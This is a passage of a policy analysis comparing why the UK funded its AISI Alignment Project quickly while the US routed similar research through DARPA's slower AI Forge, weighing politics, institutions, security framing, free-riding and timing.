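"Safety" had become a partisan word in Washington by 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also spoke about European rules against misinformation, which he considered censorship. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street, welcomed the speech as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation.

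Kratsios took the argument further in New Delhi a year later. He said that people use worries about risk as an excuse for bureaucracy and central control, and that what they do in the name of safety makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyrannical control". He also compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view the world had left largely unused for decades. The comparison has some merit, since too much caution can also lead to deaths and financial losses.

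Policy followed the speeches. The White House released an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on the same day as the AI Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee. The plan encouraged NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Kratsios said he wanted to "depoliticize NIST as much as possible", according to a nearly verbatim record by Lima-Strong (2026, *Transcript*). He said one of the administration's big steps was turning "a safety institute" into one for standards and innovation.

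British policy changed less than American policy when power changed hands. A Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it, renamed it and gave it a fund. Kyle announced the new name three days after Vance's speech. He also gave up the institute's work on bias and ruled out work on freedom of speech, two subjects close to Vance's complaints. This may have been a concession to Washington, but the only evidence is the timing. If so, it was a small one, because the institute kept its work on loss of control.

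Party politics explains the years before 2025 less well. The Biden administration had an AI Safety Institute and used the word "safety" freely, but Congress gave that institute $10 million a year, the same as CAISI gets now. NSF's programme for safe AI also closed to applicants under Biden, and nothing replaced it. Britain had no alignment fund then either, so the comparison isn't decisive. But it had already given its own institute £100 million, and Republican hostility to safety can't explain a gap that existed before the Republicans returned to power.

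The parties were also closer than the speeches suggest. At the January hearing, Obernolte said that Biden's institute and CAISI shared "many of the same functions", and Nonnecke considered many of the Action Plan's provisions part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI", but her examples don't obviously support a fund like AISI's. According to Lima-Strong, she cited chatbots that had encouraged users to kill themselves or others, and sexual images that people had made with the chatbot Grok.

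Politics may have affected the vocabulary more than the research. "Interpretability", "control" and "robustness" sound like engineering, and a Trump appointee could support all three without appearing to agree with Biden about safety. This would explain why AI Forge covers a fair amount of alignment under other names. Vance left room for such work when he added that he didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". The theory is plausible, but no official has said they chose the words for this reason.

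The same politics would have made it awkward for a US agency to join the British coalition. Kyle launched the fund with a call for "a co-ordinated global approach", and Irving said international coordination was necessary. Seven months later, at the summit where the UK announced its 60 awards, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

However, a coalition that gives out grants doesn't govern anybody. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) points out that the US endorsed the summit's final declaration, and infers that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The US could therefore have joined the Alignment Project without abandoning its position. Canada and Australia joined and kept full control of their own AI policy.

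### Which institutions could hand out money

AISI was already giving grants to outside researchers when it started the Alignment Project, and ministers could put money into a new fund without a new law. CAISI had no grant programme and a much smaller budget. This may explain why the governments chose differently, and it fits the timing, since AISI has made its awards and AI Forge has none publicly known. No official in either country appears to have given this as the reason.

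It also fits what Kratsios thought NIST was for. At the January hearing, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, asked him how the federal government should support work to reduce AI risks. Kratsios answered that NIST and CAISI should develop better ways to measure and evaluate models so that people could trust them, and he did not mention research grants.

In the same hearing, Lima-Strong reported, Kratsios also regretted an "unfortunate overemphasis" on testing a few of the most advanced models. He argued that most industries will use smaller models adapted to fields such as finance, health or farming, and that NIST could help most by giving them a way to test those. This is sensible for a bank or a hospital, but the few most advanced models are the ones that matter to anyone worried about loss of control. By July, Kratsios was more positive about CAISI's model testing.

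NSF, one of the partners in AI Forge, can move quickly and raise private money, which makes it hard to blame the institutions for the difference. In the months after the Action Plan, it announced a project with the chipmaker Nvidia to build open AI models for science. NSF promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, according to the House Science Committee. The total is about four times the funding for the whole Alignment Project.

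The Action Plan's proposal for public investment in automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely is an even closer comparison. By January 2026, NSF had opened a competition worth up to $100 million for a network of these laboratories. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) later put the network at $400 million, with $380 million from NSF and the rest from philanthropy. NSF's share alone is more than ten times the UK fund. NSF could also have revised and reissued its 2023 call for proposals on safe AI.

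A defender of the institutional explanation would reply that NSF could run the laboratory competition largely by itself. For AI Forge, three agencies had to agree on a design, and DARPA also wanted AI companies and the defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the research questions. The Wilson Center likewise found that, across the Action Plan, agencies had made the most progress where one department could issue a document, and the least where they depended on new money, each other, companies or foreign governments. Staff losses probably made the work harder, as Subramanyam told the hearing that NSF had lost over a third of its staff and that NIST had fired more than 400 people.

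That reply explains the delay fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the White House chose the three-agency design. The White House could have given the whole job to NSF but picked DARPA to lead, probably because it wanted methods that the armed forces could use, so the explanation again depends on what American officials meant by security.

Britain's flexible arrangements also had a drawback, since AISI could abandon its plan for a second round in 2026 with a short notice on a website.

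### Who else might pay

Most of the leading AI companies are American, and so are many of the donors who fund alignment research. US officials might therefore expect these companies and donors to pay for the research. The UK has fewer such companies, but it can gain influence by pooling money from other funders.

If a researcher anywhere finds a safer way to train AI, everyone can use it, so each country has a reason to wait for others to pay. Economists who study shared costs, such as those of military alliances, usually expect small members to leave most of the cost to large ones. By that reasoning, the UK should have waited for the US unless it expected to get something from the fund besides the research.

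There is some evidence that the UK government saw funding alignment research as a way to lead the field. Its launch announcement called Britain "uniquely positioned to lead this global effort" and said that leading researchers from the UK and its partners could "shape the direction of the field". The government also expected the fund to strengthen Britain's position as a world leader in AI. In Munich, Kyle had said that only countries with a deep understanding of AI could build the capacity they need.

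Governments put claims like these in most press releases, so they are better evidence of a benefit ministers wanted to advertise than of why ministers acted. The announcement also described Britain as home to world-leading AI companies, so the government probably did not believe that a lack of such companies forced it to bring others together.

On the American side, the closest thing to this reasoning is in two answers Kratsios gave in January, neither about alignment. In the first, he explained why the government wanted companies to join the Genesis Mission, its programme to use AI in science. According to Lima-Strong, he said that the US spends about a trillion dollars a year on research and development, that the private sector pays for and carries out roughly 70% of it, and that "we cannot do this alone."

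In the other answer, about cooling systems for data centres, Kratsios said that as a "free market person" he hoped companies already had a strong incentive to make their data centres more efficient, and that the government could look for places where federal research would speed things up. If he thought about alignment in the same way, he would expect AI companies to do most of the work, because unreliable products lose customers. But better cooling saves a company money every day, whereas preventing a disaster that would have happened years later or to someone else may earn it nothing. The hearing does not show whether he would accept this distinction.

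DARPA reasoned the opposite way when it justified AI Forge, calling the problems that companies neglect "underfunded and under-explored". It was the only American body to give a detailed public reason for funding this research, and its reason was that others were failing to fund it. DARPA limited the argument to national security, so an official could still believe that companies would take care of everything else.

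The companies could afford to. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A thousandth of that would pay for about 19 funds the size of the Alignment Project, but this does not show that the companies were willing to spend it on outside alignment research. Donors had not filled the gap either. Transformer estimated that even the largest donor spent less on such work in 2024 than the UK fund had available at its launch.

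American money helped pay for the British fund, through OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others. This is probably the best evidence that Britain gained by bringing funders together, since no comparable American public fund was seeking that money. Canada and Australia, which like Britain have few of the leading AI companies, both joined. There is no sign that any official in Washington concluded that Britain was handling the matter and that US companies were already contributing, though one could have.

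### A difference of timing and channel

The two governments may have wanted much the same thing, and the US may just have been slower. Transformer took a similar view when the Alignment Project opened, noting that the White House had called for "similar funding" a week earlier and treating the British announcement as "yet another endorsement" of the case for solving alignment. A year later, some people in the field saw AI Forge the same way. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, presents it as a way to get alignment research into government and military use.

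The content of the American programme gives this view some support. In its first report, DARPA discusses misaligned goals openly and says it based its list of challenges partly on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. So DARPA's engineers probably didn't add the discussion of misalignment against the White House's wishes.

AI Forge's pace was also typical of the plan. The Wilson Center checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations on 27 August 2026 and found that the administration had completed a public administrative output, such as a report or a new programme, for only seven. The administration had partly carried out another 54 and was still working on nine. Nobody outside government could verify any progress on the remaining 33.

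When AISI announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, a week after the White House published its Action Plan, it already had a research agenda, a list of funders and an application form. It must have begun preparing these well before the Action Plan came out, so Britain was not following an American lead. The White House had published recommendations but no call for proposals. Researchers could apply to the Alignment Project about a year before they could apply to AI Forge, but NSF's call of February 2023 came more than two years before either.

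But the two programmes also have different purposes, which timing can't explain. Only three of the first 15 AI Forge challenges clearly involve systems whose own goals go wrong. DARPA begins its report with AI's growing role in "warfighting functions" and links the research to "American AI dominance". It hopes the results will let decision-makers use advanced AI "with justified confidence". The British fund has no military users, and AISI described its aim as preventing AI from endangering people.

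Both governments wanted people to use more AI and hoped that research would make it trustworthy enough for them to do so. Kyle said in Munich that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, and Kratsios named trust as one of the two main limits on its use in America. The governments differed more over who the first users would be.

A long delay can also be a sign of low priority. NSF opened its competition for remotely run laboratories within about six months of the Action Plan. If the administration had considered the control of AI equally urgent, it could presumably have found a faster way to fund that research too.

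One argument that the difference is mainly one of timing is that Britain has fallen behind its own schedule. In early December 2026 AISI had no alignment competition open and no public date for one, while the AI Forge organisers still expected a new call about every six months. If they keep to that and AISI does not hold another competition, only the US could have a regular public competition for this kind of research by the end of 2027.

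### How far the evidence goes

The five explanations mostly account for different parts of the contrast, so they are largely compatible. The table matches each part with the explanation that fits it best and separates what officials have said from inference.

| Difference | Best explanation | What officials have said | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK paid for research on misaligned AI as a danger to the public | A broad meaning of security | Kyle called loss of control a security risk and alignment a matter of national security | That this persuaded the government to pay |
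| The US gave the lead to a defence agency | A stronger focus on adversaries and military use | Vance stressed hostile regimes, and DARPA stressed military needs | Why the White House chose DARPA over NSF |
| The US programme avoids "safety" and "alignment" in its title | Party politics | Vance and Kratsios attacked the emphasis on safety | That this affected the names in AI Forge |
| AISI made its awards much sooner | Institutional form | Little, though the dates are clear | That coordination between agencies caused the delay |
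| The UK sought foreign partners | National position | The government wanted to lead and shape the field | That this was a reason for the fund and not just a benefit |
| NSF did not renew its 2023 programme | None of the five | Nothing | Everything |

The explanation based on the meaning of security has the most direct support, because Kyle made the same argument before and during the fund's launch. The evidence is weaker for the US, where politicians' speeches and DARPA's report support different conclusions. Both governments agreed that people need to be able to control advanced AI and that public money should help, but they had different users in mind and did not consider the work equally urgent. The idea that they differed mainly in timing and funding channel is therefore about half right.

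Party politics explains the two governments' language well but does little to explain their funding. Institutional form explains some of the delay, but NSF's other programmes show that the US could have moved faster. The claim that American officials left alignment to companies and donors is the weakest. Nobody has produced a statement in which officials say this, and DARPA's argument for AI Forge contradicts it, at least for national security.

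Internal papers might settle some of this. A British department would normally write a business case before committing millions of pounds to a new fund, and the Alignment Project's may set out the benefits ministers expected. The most useful American papers would be drafts of the Action Plan's section on interpretability, control and robustness, particularly if an earlier version named a different agency to lead the research programme.
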